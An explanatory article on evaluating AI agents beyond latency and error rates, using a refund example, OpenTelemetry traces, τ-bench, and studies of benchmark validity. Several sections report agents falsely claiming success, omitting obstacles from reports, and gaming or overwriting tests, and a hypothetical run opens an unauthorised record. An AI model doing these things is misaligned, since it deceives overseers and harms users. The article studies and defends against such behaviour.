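# Semantic evaluation of AI agent decisions: judging correctness, safety and progress beyond latency and error rates

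## What semantic evaluation checks that operational monitoring does not

Semantic evaluation checks whether an AI agent's actions were correct, permitted and useful for its goal. Operational monitoring, the older practice, measures how well the software around the agent runs. An agent can respond quickly, raise no errors and still do the wrong thing. Engineers who run web services usually treat a service as healthy when it returns HTTP 200, the code for a successful request. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares agent software with classical operating systems, rejects that habit for agents, stating that "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence."

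An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools over several steps and reading what they return. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a database query or a payment. A step is one tool call or message by the agent, together with the observation that follows, which is whatever the tool or the environment returns. The trajectory of a run is the request, all the steps in order and the final reply. A trace is the telemetry that stores a trajectory.

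### Operational metrics

Most agent dashboards show latency, error rate, throughput and token cost. Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer, in *What is AI agent evaluation?*, define latency as the time an agent takes to process a request and return a result. Throughput is the number of requests a service completes in a given time. Token cost is the price of the text the model reads and writes, which providers bill in small units called tokens.

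Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer define error rate as the percentage of incorrect outputs or failed operations. A monitoring system can count failed operations on its own, since a timeout or an exception leaves a code, but counting incorrect outputs requires some knowledge of the correct output. In practice, the error rate on a dashboard covers only failed operations. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, computes its per-call error rate by searching each observation for error keywords, and labels the result a lower bound that ignores semantic errors.

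Operational metrics can also misrepresent the operations they measure. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives two cases. If the code that retries a rejected request sits outside the timed operation, a rejection followed by a success looks like one fast call. And OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text that the provider had already cached, while Anthropic's leaves it out, so a heavily cached Anthropic call looks almost free beside an identical OpenAI call on the same chart. Both faults can be fixed in the measuring code. But even if all four numbers were measured perfectly, an operator could not tell from them whether a customer received the right amount of money.

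### A refund in six steps

Take an invented case. A customer of an online shop asks a support agent to refund a $120 order. The shop's policy sets a 15% restocking fee on such returns, which comes to $18, so the agent may refund $102. A sound run has six steps:

1. **Verify the customer.** The agent compares the customer's details with the account, and the tool confirms a match.
2. **Look up the order.** The tool returns one order, paid by card, for $120.
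3. **Read the policy.** The tool returns the policy text, with the 15% fee and a rule that the agent must check eligibility before any refund.
4. **Check eligibility.** The tool returns that the order qualifies, with the fee.
5. **Refund.** The agent sends $102 to the customer's card, and the payment tool returns a confirmation.
6. **Reply.** The agent tells the customer that $102 is on its way and explains the $18 fee.

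In a faulty version of the run, the agent reads the policy and immediately refunds $120, the figure it saw in the order record. The payment tool accepts the amount because it is no more than the customer paid. The agent then writes that it has handled the return under the shop's policy and that $120 is on its way.

This second run looks slightly better than the first on the dashboard. All four of its tool calls returned normally, so its error rate is zero. It made one fewer call, so it finished sooner and used fewer tokens. An alert on latency or cost would be more likely to fire on the first run, which was the sound one.

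In *Your AI models are healthy*, List (2026) describes looking at an all-green dashboard without knowing whether the agent is doing a good job. Her example is an agent that takes 25 seconds to update a customer record. It fetches the same customer information three times, calls a model again to interpret a response it already has, and hands part of the work to another agent that first needs its own context, yet all of these operations succeed. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes a model that returns a thousand well-formed responses in a row. Their quality starts to decline at the five-hundredth, but no infrastructure metric changes. These practitioners' illustrations don't show how often such problems occur, but they do show that operational metrics can look the same whether an agent works well or badly.

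Stricter checks on each tool call can still miss a wrong decision. Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer list five rule-based checks: whether the function name is right, whether all required parameters are present, whether each value has the right type, whether it falls in the allowed set, and whether the agent has invented a parameter. A refund call with the amount 120 passes all five. They also describe a semantic check, parameter value grounding, in which a language model decides whether each value comes from the user's text, earlier tool outputs or the tool's documented defaults. The faulty call passes that too, because the $120 comes from the order record. Grounding would catch an amount the agent made up, but here the agent misused a real one, and the mistake can only be found by comparing the call with the policy.

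### Five questions about one run

An evaluator, meaning any script, person or model that gives a verdict on a run, can ask at least five separate things about the refund:

- Is the final state right? The final state is the condition of the database, files or application when the run ends, in this case the amount on the customer's card.
- Did the agent follow the required procedure?
- Did it tell the user the truth?
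- Did each step help?
- Did it do anything unsafe? An unsafe action is one that the agent executed and that exceeds its authority or causes harm, whoever asked for it.

It is tempting to fold these into one score. Small changes to the refund run show why that loses information.

| Run | Final state right | Procedure followed | Reply truthful | Every step useful | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
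| Sound run, $102 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No eligibility check, $120 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No eligibility check, $102 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| All checks, payment put on hold, agent reports it as paid | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same order looked up three times, then as the sound run | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Another customer's payment record opened, then as the sound run | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

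The third run is a corrupt success, meaning that it reached the right final state by breaking a required rule. The customer gets exactly $102, so an evaluator that checks only the account will find nothing wrong, although the same agent would also have refunded an ineligible order. The last column is debatable because it depends on how the shop worded its policy. If the policy gives an agent no authority to refund anything before the check, then the $102 payment was unauthorised too.

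In the fourth run, the agent did everything in order but then reported a payment that had not happened. This is a false success, meaning a failed run that the agent reports as done. The $120 run is also a false success, because the agent presented an overpayment as a return handled under the policy. In the last run, the agent opened a record that it did not need for this refund and had no authority to read. Reading a record does not change the database, so the final state was the same as in the sound run, and an evaluator can find the fault only in the list of calls.

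*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) draws a similar distinction using recorded runs on GAIA, a set of test questions for general assistants. It separates runs that never reach a final answer, answers weakly supported by the evidence, and correct answers reached with redundant work, and argues that final-answer accuracy is too coarse to tell them apart. The study covers a single agent configuration and checks correctness on only 30 traces, so it supports the distinction but provides little evidence of how common each case is.

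The five answers also affect an operational number, the cost of a successful task. List separates this from the cost of a request and the cost of a completed task, and calculates it by dividing the total spend, including failed attempts, by the number of tasks that met the definition of success. Suppose 100 refund runs all complete and cost $10 in total, or 10 cents each. If 20 of them paid the wrong amount, each successful run cost 12.5 cents, not counting the money the shop overpaid. A cheaper model could lower the cost per completed run but raise the cost per successful run. The $10 total is available from the operational dashboard, but counting the 80 successful runs requires semantic evaluation.

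### What a trace has to store

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual distinction between traces and metrics. A trace is a complete record of every model call, tool call and change of state, while metrics are aggregates over many traces. Aggregation discards the information needed to judge the refund case, because an average over a thousand refund calls doesn't show whether one of them should have been $102.

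To judge the refund, an evaluator needs the arguments of each tool call, because they include the amount. It needs the observations to tell a confirmed payment from one on hold, and the policy text as it stood at the time of the run, because $120 would seem correct without the 15% clause. It also needs the state of the account before and after each write, since the tool's confirmation could be wrong, and the reply, to check it against the other evidence.

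Early steps matter as much as late ones. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes "temporal displacement", in which a stale memory record at step 3 surfaces as a failure at step 18. The same could happen over fewer steps in the refund case if the tool in step 3 returned last year's policy, from before the shop introduced the fee. A refund of $120 would then be consistent with what the agent had read, and the fault would lie in the document store. An evaluator that saw only the last two steps would blame the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around agents, recommends logging every model call, tool call, memory access and decision branch, with links from each action to the events that caused it.

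### How OpenTelemetry records an agent run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software emits telemetry, so that tools from different vendors can read the same records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, a parent span and a set of named fields. The project's semantic conventions for generative AI fix the names of those fields for model and agent software. ("Semantic" here refers to agreed meanings of field names. It has nothing to do with whether an agent acted correctly.)

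Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the refund run produces a tree of spans. The top span, `invoke_agent`, covers the whole run and can include the agent's name and version. Below it are one span for each model call and one `execute_tool` span for each tool call, with the tool's name in the span's name. If an operation fails, its span also includes an error type.

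The tree leaves out content by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* mark the arguments and result of a tool call as opt-in, and advise against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs unless the developer asks for them. Holloran notes that the relevant setting defaults to "no content". There are sound reasons for this, since the material is often large and often sensitive, and people who may read operational telemetry are not always allowed to read customer data.

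In the refund example, the default traces of a $102 payment and a $120 payment therefore look the same. Each has an `execute_tool` span for the refund, with a duration and no error. The skipped eligibility check is easier to spot because its span is missing, but a missing span can mean either that the agent skipped the check or that nobody instrumented it. Application code often runs tools directly, where automatic instrumentation doesn't capture the calls, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument them by hand. List makes the same point about automatic tracing in Microsoft's agent platform and advises teams to plan for it early, because a strange run is much harder to investigate if part of it wasn't recorded.

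OpenTelemetry recommends two ways to record the content. Teams can put it on the spans themselves, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as pre-production, where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only references on the spans.

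Opting in still does not cover everything on the list above. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* registry has no field for the state of a record before and after a write, so a team has to capture those states itself or query the database afterwards. The field for retrieved documents requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If the agent finds the refund policy through search, the trace may show which document it found but not the document's text that day.

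OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also define an event for recording verdicts, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds the name of the evaluation, a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and a free-text explanation. The event attaches to the span under evaluation where possible, and otherwise carries the identifier of the model's response. For the faulty refund, a team might attach an event named "refund amount" to the run, with the label "fail" and the explanation that the policy allowed $102. The label matters because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the event entered the conventions with version 1.38. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, stresses that OpenTelemetry only carries the result, so another system has to produce it.

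OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still changing. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang. Holloran reports that everything in it still had the status "Development" in early December 2026, which means that field names can change, and he advises teams to pin the versions they use. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October, before the conventions were stable. Elsewhere, coverage depends on instrumenting each new framework, which OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes as substantial engineering work. The project has been testing whether a team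 of agents can do much of that work under human review.

### Views

An evaluator rarely reads the whole trace of a run, even when all of it is stored. The part it receives, called its view, limits which faults it can find.

Which errors an evaluator can find in the faulty refund depends on what it is given. The request and final reply alone show a customer who asked for a refund and a polite agent who issued one. The span of the refund call alone shows a valid call and a confirmation. The whole trajectory without the policy text shows a refund equal to the order total, which looks reasonable. With the policy text as well, the evaluator can find both the missing check and the wrong amount. An evaluator given only the account balance and the authorised amount will find the $18 overpayment but miss the skipped check, and it will find no error in the run that skipped the check and paid the authorised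 $102.

Commercial tools already build this in under other names. The documentation of Splunk, a monitoring vendor, lists which part of the record each of its evaluators reads. The tool-error evaluator reads the span of a single tool call, the tool-selection evaluator reads a single model call, and the evaluator that checks whether an action advances the goal reads a trace. "Action completion", which checks whether the agent accomplished all of the user's goals, reads a whole session. "Conversation quality" also covers a session, but reads only the inputs and outputs of its traces. It checks whether the user came away satisfied or frustrated, and would probably count a customer who had just received $18 too much as satisfied.

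*Towards an Agent Operating System* calls a single model call too granular a unit of observation and a full trajectory expensive. It adds that a distribution over many runs of the same task would be more informative still but is unavailable in production. Designers of evaluators therefore have to choose how much of an agent's behavior to examine, and a verdict of "no fault found" means little unless the reader knows what the evaluator examined.

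### Counting hits and misses

Evaluators also make mistakes, and a few standard statistics describe these mistakes. A table of counts is enough to calculate all but one of the statistics. Suppose human reviewers have established which of 200 refund runs were faulty, and an evaluator then judges each run.

| | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags the run | 30 | 16 | 46 |
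| Evaluator passes the run | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- **Recall** is the share of faulty runs that the evaluator flags: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of sound runs that it flags: 16 of 160, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right: 30 of 46, or about 65%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low: here about 0.70.
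- **Cohen's kappa** measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement: here about 0.62.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to evaluators that give a score instead of a yes or no, and equals the probability that a random faulty run gets a more suspicious score than a random sound one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

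Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. The evaluator and the reviewers agree on 174 of the 200 runs, or 87%. Given how often each of them calls a run faulty, they would agree on 66.2% by chance. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. The correction matters when faults are uncommon. An evaluator that passed every run in the table would agree with the reviewers 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

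If faults become rarer but stay of the same kind, an evaluator's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, but its precision falls. At a shop where only 20 of 1,000 refund runs are faulty, the same evaluator would flag 15 of the faulty runs and 98 of the 980 sound ones. About 13% of its flags would be right, compared with 65% before.

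## Checking the final state against the agent's claim of success

A tester can check an agent's report that a task is done against the records that the task was supposed to change. A final-state check does this with a script, in four steps:

1. The tester loads a fresh copy of the database or machine, so that every run starts from the same records and nothing remains from an earlier run.
2. The agent receives the request, the tools and any policy, and works until the run ends.
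3. The script retrieves the expected result, which the task's author wrote down either as a set of changes or as conditions that should hold afterwards.
4. The script compares the actual records with the expected ones, or runs tests on them, and returns pass or fail.

In the refund example, the starting database would hold a paid $120 order, and the expected one would differ only by a $102 payment to the customer's card. The run that refunded $120 fails, however well the agent words its reply. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes such checks automatically, gives the state precedence over the conversation because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. Its checks use the conversation only for points that the state cannot settle.

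### τ-bench and τ²-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of customer-service tasks built around a check of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, calls tools that read and write a database, and must follow a written policy.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. A correct run makes one change to the database, the return of the bottle to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score multiplies two parts, each 0 or 1:

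r = r_action × r_output

The first part of the score is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string. The agent may look things up in any order and reply in any wording that includes those strings.

This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that settle the customer's choices in advance, such as which card to use. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4-turbo agent and checked every task with few or no successes for ambiguities. They also warn that a score of 1 may not guarantee success, since an agent could issue a return without first getting the confirmation the policy requires (a corrupt success).

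*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. It builds tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that introduces it, the tool calls that repair it, and assertions, which are conditions that must hold at the end, such as the phone's service status being "connected". The combinations yield 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A script confirms that each task counts as solved after the full repair and not before.

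The telecom tasks rely on assertions alone instead of comparing whole databases. A whole-database comparison catches any stray change, but it also rejects harmless differences that the author did not foresee. Assertions tolerate such differences, but an agent could restore the customer's service, change the customer's plan by mistake and still pass if no assertion covers the plan. AppWorld is a benchmark of 750 tasks in which coding agents operate nine everyday apps. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes AppWorld's unit tests as checking for both task completion and unintended changes.

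The simulated customer can also cause a failure. Barres and colleagues found that it made errors in 40% of the retail conversations they checked, including critical errors in 12%. In telecom, where the mock phone constrains what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

### One success or several in a row

An agent's results vary from run to run, so one success is weak evidence of reliability. Yao and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work like coding, where someone can test several attempts and keep the best. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which suits customer service, where each customer gets only one attempt.

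Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For a task with 3 successes in 4 trials and k = 2, there are C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs of trials. Both trials succeed in C(3, 2) = 3 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Every pair includes at least one success because only one trial failed, so pass@2 is 1.

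In the 2024 tests, an agent built on GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, with a 61% chance of success on each attempt, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, and an operator would want to know which.

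### How often failed agents report success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used final-state checks to measure false success, mainly in 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark passed 8,146 of the runs and failed 1,730.

To sort the failures, Advani applied two sets of text patterns to each agent's closing message. One set matches claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and the other matches admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counted as a false success if only the first set matched, as an honest failure if only the second did, and as ambiguous if both or neither did. Human review of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases, with a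 kappa of 0.86.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns show percentages of failed runs. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in airline and retail, and about 6% of all runs overall.

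False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. Its reasoning tended to include arguments that an action should have worked, but no check that it had. The figure for telecom may be low because the customer can check whether the phone works. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and it had just 15 false successes.

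On AppWorld, Advani could check agents' claims of success without relying on their wording, because agents finish a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. Advani compared that status with the results of the benchmark's own tests. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani dropped them, along with all runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success". These agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

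### Judges and word counts

Advani then tested whether a judge reading the run could tell false successes from real ones. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs under five conditions: with the full run, without the closing message, with a checklist, with all of the agent's own prose removed, and with an instruction to go turn by turn. The best combination, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Three of the judges also received the task's specification, including the expected actions, and scored no higher than 0.63.

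On AppWorld, the judges saw only the list of the agent's calls and, in some conditions, the task. The best result was 0.54. Sonnet 4.5's result fell from 0.37 to 0.27 when Advani added the task and a reminder that read-only calls cannot change anything.

Advani got better results with a much simpler method, training classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs and giving more weight to those that appear in few runs. On τ²-bench tasks absent from the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The same method, using the names of calls instead of words, reached 0.95 on AppWorld. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

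Advani attributes this to judges taking confident closing language as evidence of success. Three of the judges scored runs that ended with a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome. AppWorld runs have no closing message, and there the judges seem to have treated long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success. The classifier instead learned to treat many reads with no write before the claim as suspicious.

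The closing message is probably only part of the problem. Removing it raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. If it were the main problem, removing it should have helped far more.

The AppWorld figures are also less useful than the τ²-bench ones. All 1,879 AppWorld runs had failed, so the classifier and the judges were separating false successes from failures the agent had reported. An operator can already do that by reading the status field. Separating false successes from real ones is harder, and only the τ²-bench results show how well the classifier and the judges do it.

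One of the study's practical claims does not hold up as stated. Advani reports that if each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the judge's flags were also more precise, 58% against 50%. This is impossible if both methods flagged the same number of runs from the same set, because the more precise method would have found more false successes. The numbers fit a classifier tested on runs of which about 7% were false successes, and a judge tested on a sample in which nearly half were. In such a sample, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs would find only about 22% of the false successes. The comparison of AUROCs is not affected, because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

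The τ²-bench labels are also rough, since the words "has been" in a closing message are enough to match the first set of patterns. The classifiers appear to rely on more than those phrases, because when Advani trained them on the whole run except the closing message, AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924. They do depend on the domain they were trained in. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, scored about 0.69, and a linear classifier needed 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to reach 0.83. The judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, and results for judges vary considerably between studies. The ceiling of 0.65 therefore applies to these models and prompts, and a current judge might do better.

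Newer agents still leave obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A report with such an omission may contain no false statements, so patterns that match claims of completion could miss it. Checking the files would still show that the work was incomplete.

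### When the check itself is wrong

All of Advani's τ²-bench labels rely on the benchmark having scored a run as failed. If that score is wrong, an agent's truthful report of success is labelled a false success. Some scores on the airline tasks may be wrong. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found seven airline tasks in which an ambiguous policy left more than one defensible answer. τ³-bench, the next version of the benchmark, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Two of the seven depend on the same policy clause, but in τ³-bench the agent must allow a workaround to pass one and refuse it to pass the other.

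Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist separates outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity means that the check passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Of ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven fell short on outcome validity and seven on task validity.

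The checklist has three items for checks that compare states. The expected result should include every state that a successful run could produce. The comparison should cover both the records the agent should have changed and those it had no reason to touch. The expected state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to match it.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by three experts of 112 τ²-bench runs by an agent built on Kimi K2.6. The experts disagreed with the benchmark on 11 runs, and in 8 of those it had rejected valid work. In one example, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 for the two remaining flights, which were $402 and $306, and made all the expected changes to the database. The run failed because the benchmark required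 the string "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (The paper lists this example under retail, although it concerns an airline.) The paper also presents its own benchmark, which gives the researchers some interest in finding fault with others.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop software, all scored as failures by five benchmarks, and finds 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task in a way the check did not recognise, and in 7 the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records, had no detected errors in 24 runs, while OSWorld, which inspects the final state of a virtual desktop, had 10 in 57. The samples are small, and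 the two groups of human reviewers agreed only moderately on the harder cases (kappa 0.59). The study covers only runs scored as failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved.

**A final-state check can pass an agent that did nothing.** Some τ-bench tasks are impossible by design, such as a request to change a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to change. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but Zhu and colleagues point out that doing nothing also leaves it unchanged. Such tasks make up 38% of the original airline set, so an agent that returns only empty replies scores 38%, while the GPT-4o agent scores 35%. Repeated trials don't expose the problem because the empty agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 (the share of tasks passed in all eight trials) is also 38%. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a similar case in τ²-bench. A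 customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without attempting either return. The run passed because the expected final database was the same as the initial one.

Requiring a particular string in the reply means that an agent that says nothing fails, but it can create another shortcut. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent could print the whole database in its reply, which would include any required string that comes from the database. Adding this trick to the empty run raises the undeserved score on the airline tasks to 40%.

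**Tests can be too weak to catch wrong fixes.** In SWE-bench, agents fix real software bugs, and a project's tests decide whether the fix works. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from those that survived the screening. This removed much of that kind of error, but a year later researchers found 26 tasks among the 500 whose tests accepted wrong fixes.

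Weak tests often use inputs that vary too little or check for the wrong evidence of success. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, compares the output of an agent's code with that of a correct version on random numbers. It never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack vulnerable websites, in some cases by making a database pause. Its original check searched the database log for the pause command without confirming that the database had executed it, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query.

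If an agent can change the tests or the environment they run in, it can pass even good tests without doing the task. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. The password stopped the agent from reading the files but not from overwriting them, so an agent could replace every test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1 and score 100%. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify. Testers can prevent this by running the tests in a separate environment that the agent never had access to.

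### Testing a check before using it

Testers usually find such faults by applying the check to runs whose correct verdict they already know. Zhang and colleagues do this before they treat a benchmark's verdicts as ground truth. The check must accept a reference solution and reject some other runs. Deleting one of its conditions should let at least one wrong run through, which shows that the condition was needed to reject that run. Three repetitions must give the same verdicts. If a verdict contradicts the one the tester intended, a person decides which is right.

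Automatically written checks also need testing. On τ²-bench, the checks that Veritas wrote agreed with the official verdicts with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents running on the same model. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, Veritas reached only 0.47. When ordinary coding agents produced a working check, the most common mistake was rejecting correct solutions.

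For τ²-bench, the test runs include an agent's complete run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. A tester could test the refund check the same way, with the sound run, that run with the payment removed, and an empty run. Only the sound run should pass. The $120 run belongs in the set too, because a check that only looks for a refund record would wrongly accept it.

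## Checking whether the agent followed the required procedure

An evaluator has to examine the agent's steps to catch the refund run that skipped the eligibility check but still paid $102. The simplest method is to write one correct sequence of tool calls in advance, called a reference trajectory, and compare each run with it.

### Comparing a run with a reference trajectory

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines five scores for this comparison:

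- **Exact match** is 1 if the run makes the same calls as the reference in the same order, and no others.
- **In-order match** is 1 if the run makes all the reference calls in the reference order, with or without extra calls.
- **Any-order match** is 1 if the run makes all the reference calls in any order, with or without extra calls.
- **Precision** is the share of the run's calls that appear in the reference.
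- **Recall** is the share of the reference calls that appear in the run.

Precision and recall here count tool calls within one run, whereas for an evaluator they count runs.

Suppose the reference for the refund is the five tool calls from the sound run: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, and refund $102. Some other runs would score as follows.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall |
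|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before looking up the order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays first, then checks eligibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skips the policy text, since the eligibility tool returns the fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Skips the eligibility check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Looks up the payment afterwards to confirm it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

An agent that reads the policy early has done nothing wrong, but it gets the same five scores as one that pays before checking eligibility. Similarly, an agent that skips the policy text, which is harmless here, scores the same as one that skips the eligibility check. No threshold on these scores can accept the harmless run in each pair and reject the harmful one.

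A run that issued the same refund twice would pass both the in-order and the any-order match. Taken literally, Google Cloud's definition of precision would also give it a 1, because both refund calls appear in the reference, while the agent that confirmed the payment gets 0.83. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, avoids this by pairing each call with at most one reference call. It also lets the tester decide whether arguments must be identical, must include those in the reference, or don't matter. If they don't matter, a refund of $120 matches a refund of $102.

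Testers can also list several valid routes. *AuditKIT* scores a run against whichever route fits it best, and describes the result as an optimistic measure of agreement with the listed routes, not evidence that the task succeeded. But testers still have to think of the routes, and according to *DynSTEER* (2026), most trajectory evaluators rely on a single one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls checking for a fixed sequence of calls "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. In most cases, it recommends grading what the agent produced instead. Its sample grader for a refund task still requires calls to verify identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, but it does not fix the whole path.

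*Evaluation Criteria*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), recommends reference trajectories for regression tests, workflows with a prescribed order and tasks where a small deviation can change the outcome. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must fetch a product directly from a catalogue, without searching first. A run that searches first can return the right description and still break that restriction. The workflow's owner decides whether the extra search is acceptable and records the decision in the test case.

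### Rules over the trajectory

Instead of describing one acceptable path, a tester can write conditions that every acceptable path must meet. For the refund, these might be:

- **Required order.** A successful eligibility check comes before any refund.
- **Matching identity.** The order and the card belong to the customer whom the agent verified.
- **Grounded arguments.** The order number comes from the customer's messages or an earlier observation.
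- **Authorised amount.** The refund equals the order total minus the fee in the policy.
- **Call limit.** The agent refunds an order at most once.

The agent that reads the policy early meets all five conditions, while the agent that pays before checking violates the first. Code can test each condition as long as the trace includes the arguments and observations and someone has entered the fee as a number.

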